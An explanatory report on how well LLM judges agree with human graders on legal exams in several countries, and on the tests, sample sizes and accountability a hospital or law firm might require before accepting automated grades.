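On Swiss and German law exams, some LLM judges agreed with human graders about as closely as the graders agreed with each other. An LLM judge given the official points table also did fairly well on three Brazilian bar exam papers. But in Poland, GPT-4o gave 85 to 90 points out of 100 to three judgments that the official examiners had given 8 to 37. All four tests are small, and none compares the same LLM judge on matching English and non-English answers.

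### Why are legal answers hard to grade?

The language of an answer doesn't show which country's law applies. Suppose someone lends a friend money due back on 1 March 2020, and the friend never pays. In June 2025 the lender asks a chatbot in German whether the claim is still enforceable. The chatbot answers, *Die Forderung ist verjährt* (the claim is time-barred).

| Law that applies | Ordinary limitation period | Claim expires | The chatbot's answer |
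|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Three years from the end of the year in which the debt fell due | End of 2023 | Right |
| Switzerland | Ten years from the due date | March 2030 | Wrong |

The table assumes that nothing has paused or restarted the period. Unlike confusing *Besitz* with *Eigentum*, this mistake has nothing to do with translation or the grader's German. A grader can mark the answer correctly only if someone tells it which country's law to apply.

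It also needs a date, because in June 2023 the chatbot's answer would have been wrong in Germany too. The rules also change. Until a reform in 2002, Germany's ordinary limitation period was thirty years.

An answer with the right conclusion may still earn few points. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) describes the four steps that German law students must follow: state the rule, define its elements, apply them to the facts, and conclude. For the loan, a student would have to explain when the three years began and why they ended in 2023. An inattentive grader may not notice when a fluent answer fails to apply the rule to the facts.

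Lawyers may also defend different conclusions. An examination question from the University of Zurich concerns a contract between A and B, who live in Switzerland, and C, who lives in France. B wants to start arbitration against A, and the student must say whether Switzerland's Private International Law Act governs the validity of the arbitration clause. In the model answer, the professor concludes that it does not, because the Federal Supreme Court has looked at the parties to the proceedings, and A and B both live in Switzerland. The professor notes that this view is disputed. A chatbot answered that the Act applied, and an LLM judge gave this answer 0.2 out of 1.

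Parliament has since settled the dispute the other way. Since January 2021, the relevant parties under the Act have been those to the arbitration agreement, who include C. The chatbot's conclusion may therefore be right today, although it relied on an irrelevant article. The judge also misdescribed that article as a provision on foreign awards, which the next article covers. Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025), whose paper *LEXam* is the source of the example, acknowledge that some of their reference answers may be out of date because of changes in the law.

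Human graders differ widely too. Nagl and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked 15 beginners' law examinations on Germany's scale from 0 to 18, where 4 is a pass. On average, the highest and lowest grades for the same answer were 6.47 points apart, and 42% of grades fell within one point of the average for that answer. This suggests two graders typically differ by about two points, so we can't expect an automated grader to match any one grader exactly.

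### Can a judge replace one of the graders?

Fan and colleagues compared LLM judges with lawyers on Swiss law examinations. Three Swiss lawyers, all co-authors with doctoral-level training, independently graded 50 chatbot answers (37 in German and 13 in English) from 0 to 10. The LLM judges saw the question, the professor's reference answer and the chatbot's answer, and were told they were grading Swiss law school examinations.

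The lawyers' grades correlated with each other at 0.70 on average, and two lawyers typically differed by 1.95 points. Their weighted kappa was 0.49.

The team used the alternative annotator test, which leaves out one lawyer at a time, to see whether an automated judge could replace a lawyer. Suppose the other two lawyers give an answer 6 and 8, an average of 7. If the third lawyer gives it 4 and the judge gives it 6, the judge is closer to the average and wins that answer. To pass, the judge must win significantly more than half of the answers against at least half of the lawyers.

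The team's chosen judge took the lowest score from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B. It was closer than the three lawyers on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers respectively, so it passed against all three. Taking the lowest score probably worked because it corrected for leniency. On average, GPT-4o alone scored answers 1.19 points higher than the lawyers did, while Claude 4 Sonnet scored them 0.39 points lower.

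The result may be slightly optimistic, because the team compared twelve judges and combinations on the same 50 answers before choosing this one. The lawyers' disagreements also make the test easier to score well on than it sounds. A program that gave every answer 4 out of 10 would have had a win rate of about 51%, which isn't enough to pass.

Nagl and colleagues ran a similar test under German law. They took 15 examination cases and selected three solutions to each, one written by a person without AI, one by a person using AI, and one by a chatbot. Three of the five human graders reviewed each of the 45 solutions without knowing who had written it. The main automated judge, GPT-5.4-mini, received the case, a reference solution and the solution to be graded, and used the same rubric as the human graders, with ten criteria worth up to 100 points in total.

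The judge's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.76, and Cohen's kappa was 0.60. Neither figure shows whether the judge was too lenient or too strict. The ranking of chatbots was stable across six judges, but only two of the six are reported as good enough to replace a reviewer for grading human-written solutions.

In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues found that their judges agreed less with experts on human-written answers, which tend to be shorter, than on chatbots' answers. They attribute this to a prompt designed for chatbots. A law firm would need to retest its chatbot grader before using it on trainees' work.

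### Grading with an official points table

The written part of the Brazilian bar examination has one legal document worth 5 points and four questions worth 1.25 points each. Pires, Malaquias Junior and Nogueira (2025), in *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs*, transcribed three handwritten exam papers that candidates had shared online with their official grades, which gave 15 graded items. Each judge saw the question, the maximum score, and the examiners' commented answer and table of points.

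The table is detailed. In one criminal law question, a candidate earns 0.35 points for writing that a convicted person's death ends the punishment, 0.20 for the legal principle behind this, and 0.10 for citing a suitable provision.

| Paper | Official total | o1 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | 10.00 | 9.80 | 10.35 | 9.40 |
| Civil law | 6.10 | 7.50 | 7.75 | 7.45 |
| Labour law | 8.15 | 8.15 | 7.35 | 7.79 |

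OpenAI's o1 was the most accurate on average, but its perfect match on the labour law paper's total score was partly luck. It gave the legal document 0.40 points too many and one question 0.60 too few, and two smaller errors offset the remaining 0.20.

The civil law paper is more worrying because the candidate barely passed, with a pass mark of 6, yet all three judges gave more than 7. If they were equally generous to a paper that deserved 5, they would pass it. The study couldn't test this because all three papers had passed.

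The paper claims a strong correlation between o1 and the examiners but reports only average errors. Dividing each item's score by its maximum gives a correlation of about 0.81 from the published figures. Five of the 15 items come from the exam paper with a perfect score.

GPT-4o also made mistakes unrelated to law. It gave 2.0 points for a question worth 1.25, which pushed the criminal law total above 10, and it added up its own points incorrectly on two legal documents. A simple program could catch both kinds of error by checking each score against its maximum and redoing the addition.

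### Three failed judgments that GPT-4o passed

The unfavourable result comes from the 2025 examination for new members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three language models take the examination. In the written part, each model drafted a judgment in a fictional case. The official committee and GPT-4o both graded the three judgments. GPT-4o was given a rubric with eight criteria and a list of the correct legal points. The pass mark was 50 out of 100.

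| Model that wrote the judgment | Total, committee | Total, GPT-4o | Legal provisions (30 points), committee | Legal provisions, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

GPT-4o came closest to agreeing with the committee on language, which was worth only 10 points, and disagreed most on the law and the facts. The committee found irrelevant case law, misapplied provisions and a citation of a nonexistent article. GPT-4o's comments mostly didn't mention such faults.

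Karp and colleagues conclude that the automated grader, GPT-4o, gave too much credit for style and length. This may be true of its grade for the judgment by GPT-4.1, which looked professional at first glance. It doesn't explain the 85 points for the judgment by Bielik, a Polish model. The committee called that text too short to be comprehensible and gave it 3 out of 10 for language. The text also lacked a complete header and signatures, which a grader could notice without knowing any procurement law. The committee gave the judgment's construction 1 point out of 20, and GPT-4o gave it 15.

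The committee knew that AI had written the texts, which could have made it harsher. Its members denied this, saying the texts were far worse than those of human candidates. Bias might explain some of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain all 51 to 77 points, given the specific errors the committee identified. With only three judgments on a single case, the study can't show how often GPT-4o would fail this badly.

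### Why do the results differ?

| Examination | Answers | Human graders | What the judge saw | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss law, German and English | 50 by chatbots | Three lawyers, all answers | Reference answer | Closer than the left-out lawyer on 68% to 74% of answers |
| German law | 45 by people and chatbots | Five graders, three per answer | Reference solution and ten-part rubric | Correlation 0.76, kappa 0.60 |
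| Brazilian bar, Portuguese | 3 papers, 15 items | Official examiners | Commented answer and points table | o1's totals off by 0.2, 1.4 and 0 out of 10 |
| Polish appeal chamber | 3 by language models | Official committee | List of correct points and eight-part rubric | GPT-4o's totals off by 51, 60 and 77 out of 100 |

GPT-4o was a judge in three of the four tests, so the age of the judge model doesn't explain the difference. On a 10-point scale, its grades were 1.19 points too high on average in Switzerland, between 0.80 too low and 1.65 too high in Brazil, and 5.1 to 7.7 too high in Poland. A newer model might do better on the Polish judgments, but nobody seems to have tried one. All the judge models in the table are now at least several months behind the leading models.

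The marking scheme is a more plausible explanation. All four judges had some version of the right answer, so having one isn't enough to ensure agreement with lawyers. In Brazil, the points table tied each fraction of a point to something the candidate had to write. In Poland, GPT-4o had 30 points to give for legal provisions, but its instructions didn't tie them to particular provisions. The committee also seems to have applied a standard that GPT-4o's rubric left out. It criticised judgments that only cited provisions already mentioned in the case.

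But the Swiss judges did well with a reference answer and usually no points table, so a detailed one can't be essential. No study in the table had a judge grade the same answers with and without a marking scheme, so the size of its effect is unknown. Karp and colleagues could find out with little extra work by dividing the 30 points among specific provisions and having GPT-4o grade the three judgments again.

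Giving an automated grader the relevant law can also help. Pires and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Ryu and colleagues of Korean legal questions, in which the grader agreed better with legal experts when it received relevant legal documents, and detected factual errors it had missed without them. Such documents could also help with the problem of dates, if they are up to date and from the right country.

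The quality of the answers also matters, because a lenient grader can't add many points to answers that already deserve nearly full marks. On the Brazilian civil law paper, the graders could have given at most 3.9 points too many, and GPT-4o gave 1.65 too many, or 42% of that maximum. The Polish judgments were so poor that GPT-4o could have given 63 to 92 points too many, and it gave 81% to 86% of the maximum. GPT-4o was therefore more lenient on the Polish judgments, but their low quality also made its leniency much more visible. A law firm should include plenty of bad answers in its tests, since those are the ones it needs the grader to catch.

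### Correlation and pass marks

A wide range of quality also raises the correlation between a judge and human graders, even if the judge makes errors of the same size. Suppose the human grades are exact and the judge adds random errors. Write σ_q for the standard deviation of the answers' quality and σ_e for that of the judge's errors. The correlation is then

r = σ_q / √(σ_q² + σ_e²)

With σ_e = 2 points, the correlation r is 0.83 if answer quality varies by 3 points and 0.45 if it varies by 1. The Swiss sample included answers from deliberately weak chatbots, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. A firm that compares three good chatbots can expect a lower correlation.

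Correlation also ignores the level of the scores. In Poland, GPT-4o's three totals correlate with the committee's at 0.80, higher than the 0.76 in the German study. Three pairs of scores are far too few for a meaningful correlation, but they show how misleading the measure can be. Lin's concordance correlation, which also accounts for level, is 0.01 for the same Polish scores.

A judge's leniency matters most when many answers lie near the pass mark. On 581 published German cases, Nagl and colleagues' judge gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 an average of 51.5 points out of 100 and passed 50% of its answers. It gave GPT-5.4 an average of 60.4 points and passed 78%. A judge that was nine points too generous could raise the pass rate by a similar 28 percentage points, even if the answers were no better.

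### Does the same judge do worse outside English?

The Swiss study comes closest to answering this question, because the same automated graders scored answers in German and English. The table shows how well the grades from four of them correlated with the average of the three lawyers' grades.

| Judge | English (13 answers) | German (37 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | 0.79 |
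| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.88 | 0.84 |

All four automated graders did better in English. In German, they did about as well as another lawyer would. If two lawyers' grades correlate at 0.70, a fourth lawyer's grades should correlate with the average of three others at about 0.78. The 0.78 is a fairer comparison than 0.70 because an average of three grades is more reliable than a single one.

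The gap is uncertain because there are so few English answers. For GPT-4o, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.76 to 0.98 in English and from 0.58 to 0.87 in German. The checklist in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* covers whether researchers reported such estimates and validated the judge for each language.

Fan and colleagues describe the language effects as minor and statistically insignificant. Their significance test, however, concerns the level of the scores, specifically whether the difference between the judge's score and the lawyers' average depends on the language. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the published result implies a shift of about 0.6 standard deviations between the languages (p = 0.066). A shift of that size could matter for a pass mark, and 13 English answers are too few to confirm it or rule it out.

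Even a clear gap between English and German wouldn't show that language caused it. The English and German questions come from different examinations, and the team didn't translate them because legal meaning can change in translation. Chatbots scored higher on English questions than on German ones, and higher on international law than on Swiss law. If the English courses covered more international law, which appears more often in models' training text, the subject rather than the language could explain both patterns.

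The same problem arises when a firm applies the results to another country's law. Good results on Swiss law in German show that a grader can read German legal writing and compare it with a Swiss reference answer. The grader may still be unable to tell whether an answer is right under Austrian law, or to detect that a chatbot has applied the Swiss ten-year period to a German loan. The firm could test this by having it grade the same answer to two questions that differ only in the country they name.

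In *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025), the automated judge is given instructions in English, but the legal text, the reference and the chatbot's answer stay in the original language. This avoids errors from translating the prompt. Whatever language the instructions are in, the judge still has to be told which country's law applies, and as of what date.

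These comparisons with lawyers cover German, English, Portuguese and Polish, plus Korean through a summary of an older study. They don't show how well automated judges agree with lawyers in Chinese, Japanese, French or Arabic. Nagl and colleagues list legal benchmarks for China, Korea, Greece and Thailand, but a benchmark supports the use of an automated judge only if lawyers have also graded a sample of the answers. All the automated graders here are LLM judges, as in the comparisons with physicians, so the results don't measure how well a reward model would agree with lawyers.

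## What would a doctor or a lawyer need to see before accepting an automated grade?

A doctor or a lawyer would probably want evidence that the grader agrees with specialists who work in the language about as well as those specialists agree with each other, and that it rarely passes a dangerous answer. Measuring agreement takes about 100 answers per language, but showing that the grader rarely passes dangerous answers can take thousands, because such answers are rare. Surveys asking doctors and lawyers about this are hard to find, so most of these requirements are inferences from professional duties, the law and research on graders.

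### What have doctors and lawyers said?

The closest study of doctors is *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), which looked at how physicians assess case analyses written by language models. It concerns trust in the analyses themselves, not in grades that another program gives them. According to the paper, most studies of medical models overlook how physicians interpret and trust what the models write.

Researchers have surveyed lawyers more often, but on broader subjects. *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) cites several such surveys, including the Florida Bar's 2024 survey of its members on artificial intelligence and the 2024 UK Judicial Attitude Survey. Automated grading does not appear in any of their titles. A lawyer who is willing to use a chatbot for research might still refuse to let another program approve the chatbot's answers.

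According to *Artificial Authority*, a paper on LLM judges in healthcare, clinicians have traditionally relied on training, peer-reviewed research, regulatory oversight and professional consensus. An automated grade comes with none of these unless someone supplies them, for example by publishing a test of the grader against local specialists.

### What does the law already require?

HHS's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024), a rule from the US Department of Health and Human Services, applies Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in federally funded health programs. The rule's text in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, covers machine translation directly. A qualified human translator must review a machine translation in any of these cases:

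- the text is critical to the rights, benefits or meaningful access of a person with limited English
- accuracy is essential
- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language

An instruction about a dose clearly meets the second condition. If a clinic in Texas has its chatbot write one in English and then machine-translates it into Spanish, a human translator has to review the Spanish. A high automated grade doesn't replace that review, however accurate the grader is.

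The rule is harder to apply to a chatbot that writes in Spanish from the start, because there is no source text to translate. It also seems to matter little for an English translation that the clinic makes only for grading, since the patient never reads it. Both points are interpretations of the rule's wording, and a regulator might disagree.

The translator must also be qualified. The American Translators Association's *Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act and Language Access* explains that a qualified translator must show proficiency in written English and the other language. In a letter on the rule, HHS names variations in dialect and regional expressions as a key factor in accurate translation, so a reviewer who knows only one country's Spanish may not be enough for every patient.

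The European Union's AI Act places duties on "high-risk" systems, and whether a grader counts as high-risk depends on its intended use. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that help courts research and apply the law and systems that evaluate learning outcomes in education. A grader that marks law students' exams would probably be in the education category. One that a law firm uses to compare two chatbots probably wouldn't be on the list. The duties for listed uses start on 2 December 2027.

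AI in regulated products, which can include medical devices, is a separate category with duties that start on 2 August 2028. A grader that decides which answers reach patients might count as part of such a product. A hospital that uses its grader only to compare vendors has a stronger case that the grader falls outside this category.

### How often do researchers check their judges?

A hospital can't assume that a published multilingual study tested its LLM judge in Korean, or in any language. The review *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* found 650 papers in the main archive of language-processing research that mention LLM judges. It selected 33 that use a judge to evaluate text in a multilingual or low-resource setting. Of these, 23 compared the judge with people or with established correct labels in at least one language. The table breaks this down, using the review's notes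 on each paper.

| Where the study compared its judge with people or correct labels | Studies |
|---|---|
| In every language it graded | 15 |
| In some of its languages | 3 |
| In English only | 2 |
| In languages it doesn't specify | 3 |
| Nowhere | 10 |

Fewer than half of the studies checked every language they graded, and two of those 15 covered only one language. One study built a judge for conversations in five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English. Another used GPT-4o as its only judge of Nepali text and justified the choice by citing earlier work on the model's multilingual abilities.

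Two of the checked studies tested automated judges on legal or medical text. Rolshoven and colleagues (2025) had one grade summaries of court decisions in German, French and Italian. According to the review, its overall score correlated with lawyers' ratings at only 0.26. The correlation was 0.27 to 0.30 on concrete points such as the articles of law cited, and 0.07 on clarity and coherence. Niculae and colleagues (2025) found that automated judges did poorly on 100 exchanges between Romanian doctors and patients until the team optimised them for the task.

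The review recommends validating the judge in each language, keeping people involved, checking whether a simpler measure would work as well, and considering how the system will be used in practice. A simpler measure, such as a short program that compares the dose in an answer with the dose in the prescription, may be more dependable than any judge.

Its checklist also covers the human evaluators' language skills and expertise. A hospital could ask a vendor to complete it, but a professional still needs to decide how good a result has to be, because the checklist doesn't specify that.

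### A list of requirements

The following list turns these duties and findings into tests. It is a proposal, not a published standard.

| Requirement | How to test it | What should count as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists who work in the language supply the reference grades | At least three physicians, or lawyers qualified in the country whose law applies, grade answers without seeing the automated grade | The reference grades come from translators, crowd workers or specialists reading a translation |
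| The grader agrees with specialists as well as they agree with each other | Run a replacement test separately for each language, dialect and important criterion | The grader passes only when all languages are pooled |
| It rarely misses a dangerous error | Count how many answers that specialists call dangerous it passes | The upper limit on the miss rate is above a figure fixed in advance |
| A professional can check its reasons | Specialists read its reasons for a sample of passes and failures | The reasons are missing, vague or wrong, even if the grade is right |
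| Someone repeats the tests after a change | Rerun them when the judge, prompt, rubric, translator or chatbot changes | The vendor can update the model without telling the hospital |
| A named person is responsible | Record who approved the grader, for what use, and who can switch it off | Nobody has the authority to stop it |

Each criterion needs its own test because a judge can be good at one and poor at another. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites Williams and colleagues, who compared five LLM judges with clinicians. Even the best judge reproduced human ratings on only some of the eleven criteria, and combining several judges improved agreement only a little. It also cites a study by Shi and colleagues in which ratings from more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of AI evaluators on the same real cases. It concludes that physicians should remain the main reference.

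### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a test for the second requirement. The test needs at least three specialists to grade the same answers. It should use at least 30 answers, and 50 to 100 are usually enough. Fan and colleagues used this test to compare LLM judges with Swiss lawyers.

Suppose three Korean physicians and a judge each mark 100 answers as pass or fail. The test then works as follows.

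1. Leave out one physician.
2. For each answer, calculate the share of the other two physicians who gave the same grade as the judge. Do the same for the physician who was left out.
3. Give the judge a win if its share is at least as high as the physician's, and give the physician a win if the reverse is true. In a tie, both get a win. Write ρ_f for the judge's share of wins and ρ_h for the physician's.
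4. Test whether ρ_f is significantly greater than ρ_h − ε, where ε is an allowance for the judge being cheaper.
5. Repeat the steps for the other two physicians, and apply a correction for having run three tests.
6. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of the physicians.

For scores from 1 to 10, the second step instead measures how far each grade is from the others' grades. The fourth step uses an ordinary t-test:

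t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n), where d̄ = ρ_h − ρ_f

Here n is the number of answers and s is the standard deviation of the differences between the physician's and the judge's wins on each answer. A strongly negative t favours the judge.

The choice of ε can decide whether the judge passes. Suppose that, out of 100 answers, the judge is closer to the other two physicians on 10, the left-out physician is closer on 18, and they tie on 72. Then ρ_f is 0.82, ρ_h is 0.90 and d̄ is 0.08. With ε = 0.2, t is −2.28 and the one-sided p-value is about 0.012. If the other two comparisons come out the same way, the judge passes, even though each physician was closer almost twice as often as the judge. With ε = 0.1, t is only −0.38 and the judge fails.

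Calderon and colleagues recommend an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. They reason that experts are reliable and expensive, so replacing them saves more. In a hospital this seems backwards, because the allowance is largest where a wrong grade can do the most harm. They accept other values if researchers justify them, including by the consequences of mistakes, and they suggest that a judge in a high-stakes field might have to beat more than half of the specialists. A hospital could reasonably start with an ε of 0.1 or less and require success against all three physicians.

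In the paper's experiments, language models passed on some tasks and failed on others, even within one dataset, which a pooled result would have hidden. When grading images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

### A judge that never fails an answer can pass

The test can pass a judge that misses every dangerous answer. Suppose 5 of the 100 Korean answers are dangerous and all three physicians recognise them, but the judge approves all 100. The judge ties with each physician on the 95 good answers and loses on the 5 dangerous ones, so d̄ is 0.05. With ε = 0.2, t is −6.8 and the judge easily passes the test. It would pass even with ε = 0.1.

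Calderon and colleagues point out this problem themselves. In one of their datasets, human raters gave summaries the top score for consistency 89% of the time. Mistral-7B, a small model, passed on that criterion largely because it gave top scores about as often, but its scores across the whole dataset had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human ones.

They propose weighting each answer by the inverse of how common its correct grade is. In the Korean example, the 5 dangerous answers together would then count as much as the 95 good ones. The useless judge's d̄ would rise from 0.05 to 0.5, and the judge would fail. A hospital should ask for the weighted version whenever bad answers are rare. Even with weighting, five dangerous answers are too few to show how often a better judge would miss one.

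### When different specialists grade different answers

Hospitals may find it hard to get three physicians to grade the same 100 answers. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version that needs at least three grades per answer but allows the graders to differ from one answer to the next.

A computer draws a random sample of answers, with repeats allowed, and three human grades for each. It then makes a copy in which the judge's grade replaces one of the three, and compares the agreement within the two sets. It repeats this hundreds of times. The measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, subtracts chance. Write R_h for agreement among the people and R_m for agreement after the replacement. The judge passes if

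R_m + 0.1 × (1 − R_h) > R_h

holds in about 95% of the repetitions. If the physicians' agreement is 0.60, the margin is 0.04, so agreement may fall to about 0.56. If it is only 0.20, the margin doubles to 0.08. The test is therefore more lenient where specialists agree less, and Omar and colleagues advise against using it when R_h is below 0.2. In their simulations, a judge that graded at random could pass once human agreement fell below 0.1.

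In simulations with 100 answers, the test accepted 88% of the judges that were more accurate than people and under 5% of those that were less accurate. With 200 answers, it accepted 98% of the more accurate judges.

On real data, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset (35%). They passed in 95 (47%) when each judge could use whichever prompt worked best, though part of that rise could come from having several chances to pass. The datasets covered subjects such as irony, abusive language and restaurant reviews, so the pass rates are weak evidence of how well judges would grade medical or legal answers.

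Testing a judge separately against each group of specialists is useful for dialects. Omar and colleagues simulated two groups of annotators with different views and found that a judge that followed the larger group usually passed. If most of the physicians on a Korean panel come from Seoul, a judge could pass while disagreeing with the few from Busan who know the Gyeongsang dialect well. Testing the judge against the Busan physicians alone would reveal this, but at least three of them would have to grade each answer.

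When only one specialist is available, as in some languages, Calderon and colleagues suggest testing whether the judge or a non-specialist comes closer to the specialist's grades. This test is weaker because poorly chosen non-specialists make the judge look good.

### How many dangerous answers must a hospital check?

Neither test gives extra weight to an error that could kill someone, so the hospital needs a separate limit on the dangerous errors the judge misses. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) calls for evidence that the judge meets thresholds, set in advance, for detecting clinically important errors. It also calls for an independent review of the notes the judge passed, to measure the errors it missed.

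Suppose the grader misses a share p of dangerous answers. The chance that it catches all of n dangerous answers is

(1 − p)^n

If p is 1% and n is 300, this is 0.99^300, or about 0.049. So a grader that misses 1% or more of dangerous answers has less than a 5% chance of catching all 300. If the hospital sees no misses in 300, it can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about 1%.

It needs more answers if it wants to allow for a few misses.

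| Misses allowed | Dangerous answers needed to show a miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

The hospital has to choose a row before it starts. If it kept adding answers after each miss until the result looked good enough, the 95% would no longer hold. Many good graders would also fail under the strictest row. A grader that misses 0.5% of dangerous answers, half the limit, would get through 300 of them without a miss only 22% of the time.

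Finding 300 dangerous answers takes more work than grading them. If 5% of the chatbot's answers are dangerous, a random sample must contain about 6,000 answers to include 300 dangerous ones. At two minutes per answer, one physician would need 200 hours to review the sample, and three physicians who each reviewed all of it would need 600 hours in total. The hospital would have to repeat this for every language, and for every dialect where it wants the same assurance.

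The 300 answers should also come from many different questions. If there are only 30 questions, a grader that handles one question well will probably catch most of the errors in all ten answers to it, so the sample provides less information than 300 answers to separate questions would.

### What does stratified sampling change?

Stratified sampling means dividing the answers into groups and reading more from some groups than from others. Suppose 10% of questions concern chest pain and drug doses, and 30% of the answers to them are dangerous. The hospital can find 300 of these dangerous answers by reading about 1,000 answers from that group. It would have to read about 10,000 answers sampled at random from all questions to find as many.

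This greatly reduces the number of answers needed to check the most serious risks, but not the number needed to show that the miss rate across all questions is below 1%. To show that with no misses allowed, wherever the grader's weak spots may be, each group has to supply dangerous answers in proportion to its share of the total. Here the high-risk group produces 60% of all dangerous answers, so it supplies 180 of the 300, which takes 600 answers. The other group supplies the remaining 120, but only about 2.2% of its answers are dangerous, so it needs 5,400 answers, which brings the total to 6,000 again.

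The hospital could also sample mainly from the answers that the grader passed, but this measures the share of passed answers that are dangerous, not the share of dangerous answers that the grader misses. Suppose the grader rejects 10% of answers and half of these are dangerous. Physicians read 300 of the passed answers and find nothing dangerous. At most about 1% of passed answers are then dangerous, which is 0.9% of all answers. The dangerous answers that the grader caught are 5% of all answers, so its miss rate could still be as high as 0.9 / 5.9, or 15%. A vendor could truthfully report the 1%, so a buyer has to ask whether the figure is a percentage of passed answers or of dangerous ones.

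Planting errors in good answers is a quicker way to get 300 dangerous ones, but it tests only the errors that physicians thought of. It seems best to use planted errors first, because there is no need to run a more expensive test on a grader that misses them.

New methods may reduce some of the work. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) presents PrecepTron, a judge trained on physicians' scores, and reports that it can adapt to a particular panel of physicians from only a handful of scored examples per task. This could help a hospital match the judge's strictness to that of its own physicians, but a handful of examples can't show that the judge rarely misses dangerous answers. Even a judge that catches ten out of ten could have a miss rate of 26%.

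### Reasons that a professional can check

A physician who receives only the grade "fail" has to reread the whole answer to find out why. The grade should come with an explanation that includes the faulty passage and the guideline or fact the passage contradicts. In law, the explanation should also include the country, the article of law and the date. An ordinary reward model would not meet this requirement because it outputs only a number.

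*LLM Agents in Law* (2026) describes how Enguehard and colleagues split a long legal answer into small points, which is closer to how lawyers look for errors and omissions. For the unpaid loan in the earlier example, the points might be the law that applies, the length of the limitation period, the day it began and the day it ended. A lawyer can check each point in a minute or two and see where the grader went wrong.

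A doctor or lawyer would need more than fluent reasons to accept an automated grade. Karp and colleagues found GPT-4o's comments on the Polish judgments superficial compared with the examiners'. An automated judge's stated reason may not be what produced its grade, so a good explanation supports that grade but doesn't show that the next one will be right.

An automated judge should also be able to withhold a grade when it lacks a sufficient basis for one. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether automated judges can identify such cases. The hospital could test this by including answers whose grade its physicians couldn't settle and answers with a vital fact removed, then counting how often the judge gives a firm grade anyway.

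### Re-testing and responsibility

*Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases* reports promising results for automated grading but says that hospitals and researchers must keep monitoring it after the first validation. If the judge or its prompt changes, the hospital can test the new version on answers that physicians have already graded, which takes little of their time. If the chatbot changes, it may make new kinds of mistakes, so physicians have to grade new answers.

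The hospital should keep its test answers private. If a vendor uses them to tune the grader, a good score on them no longer shows how well the grader will do on other answers. Guidelines and laws change, so the reference grades need a date and someone to review them.

That job could fall to the person responsible for the grader, who should also know everywhere that staff use its scores. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* points out that a team that keeps the higher-scoring version of a system is using the grader to select the system, whether or not it describes its work that way. An engineer in Seoul could select versions this way for months before anyone formally approves the grader.

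### Sorting answers and certifying them

The full list makes sense for certification, where an answer that passes goes to a patient or client without anyone else reading it. Sorting answers for human review needs much less evidence. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* presents LLM judges as potentially useful for routine monitoring and improvement at scale, not as a replacement for clinicians' review. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* describes judges that screen answers before or alongside experts.

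Suppose a chatbot drafts 1,000 answers a day, 50 of them are dangerous, and physicians have time to read 200. If they choose at random, they will find about 10 of the dangerous ones. If an automated grader picks the 200 most suspicious answers and 45 of them are dangerous, the physicians will find more than four times as many. The hospital can show this improvement with a few weeks of records.

The same grader would be unacceptable for certification, because if the hospital released the other 800 answers unread, five dangerous ones would reach patients every day. If the grader is used only for sorting, someone reads those 800 answers later, when they have time.

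If a hospital uses a grader to sort answers for physicians to review, but also sends out the answers physicians never reach, it is using the grader to certify those answers, even if nobody decided to. The hospital should therefore hold unread answers back or apply the stricter requirements for certification from the start.

### Physicians and lawyers disagree too

One objection to the list is that it sets a higher standard for programs than for people. Physicians disagreed with each other on more than a fifth of the HealthBench verdicts, and the German law graders often differed by several points. *Understanding Large Language Models in Healthcare* cites a review of 142 publications that found significant gaps in the reliability of human evaluations of language models.

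The objection to requiring perfect agreement is right, but the list doesn't include that requirement. Both replacement tests compare the judge with a typical specialist. Because human evaluators disagree, a hospital should also record who was on its panel, what they assessed and how they did it. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a scoping review of medical studies, sorts evaluations by the same details.

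The objection is weaker for dangerous errors. If two physicians each miss 10% of these errors and their mistakes are independent, only 1% will get past both. A second run of the same judge gives less protection, because it will often repeat the first run's mistake. Different judges may share mistakes too, which could be one reason combining them helped so little in the study by Williams and colleagues.

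Requiring the automated judge to miss no more than 1% of errors would still be unfair if physicians doing the same job miss 4%. The hospital can measure both rates by mixing answers with planted errors into its physicians' ordinary grading, with their agreement, and giving the same answers to the judge. If the physicians miss more errors than the judge, the hospital has a reason to use the judge as a second reader even before it is good enough to work alone.
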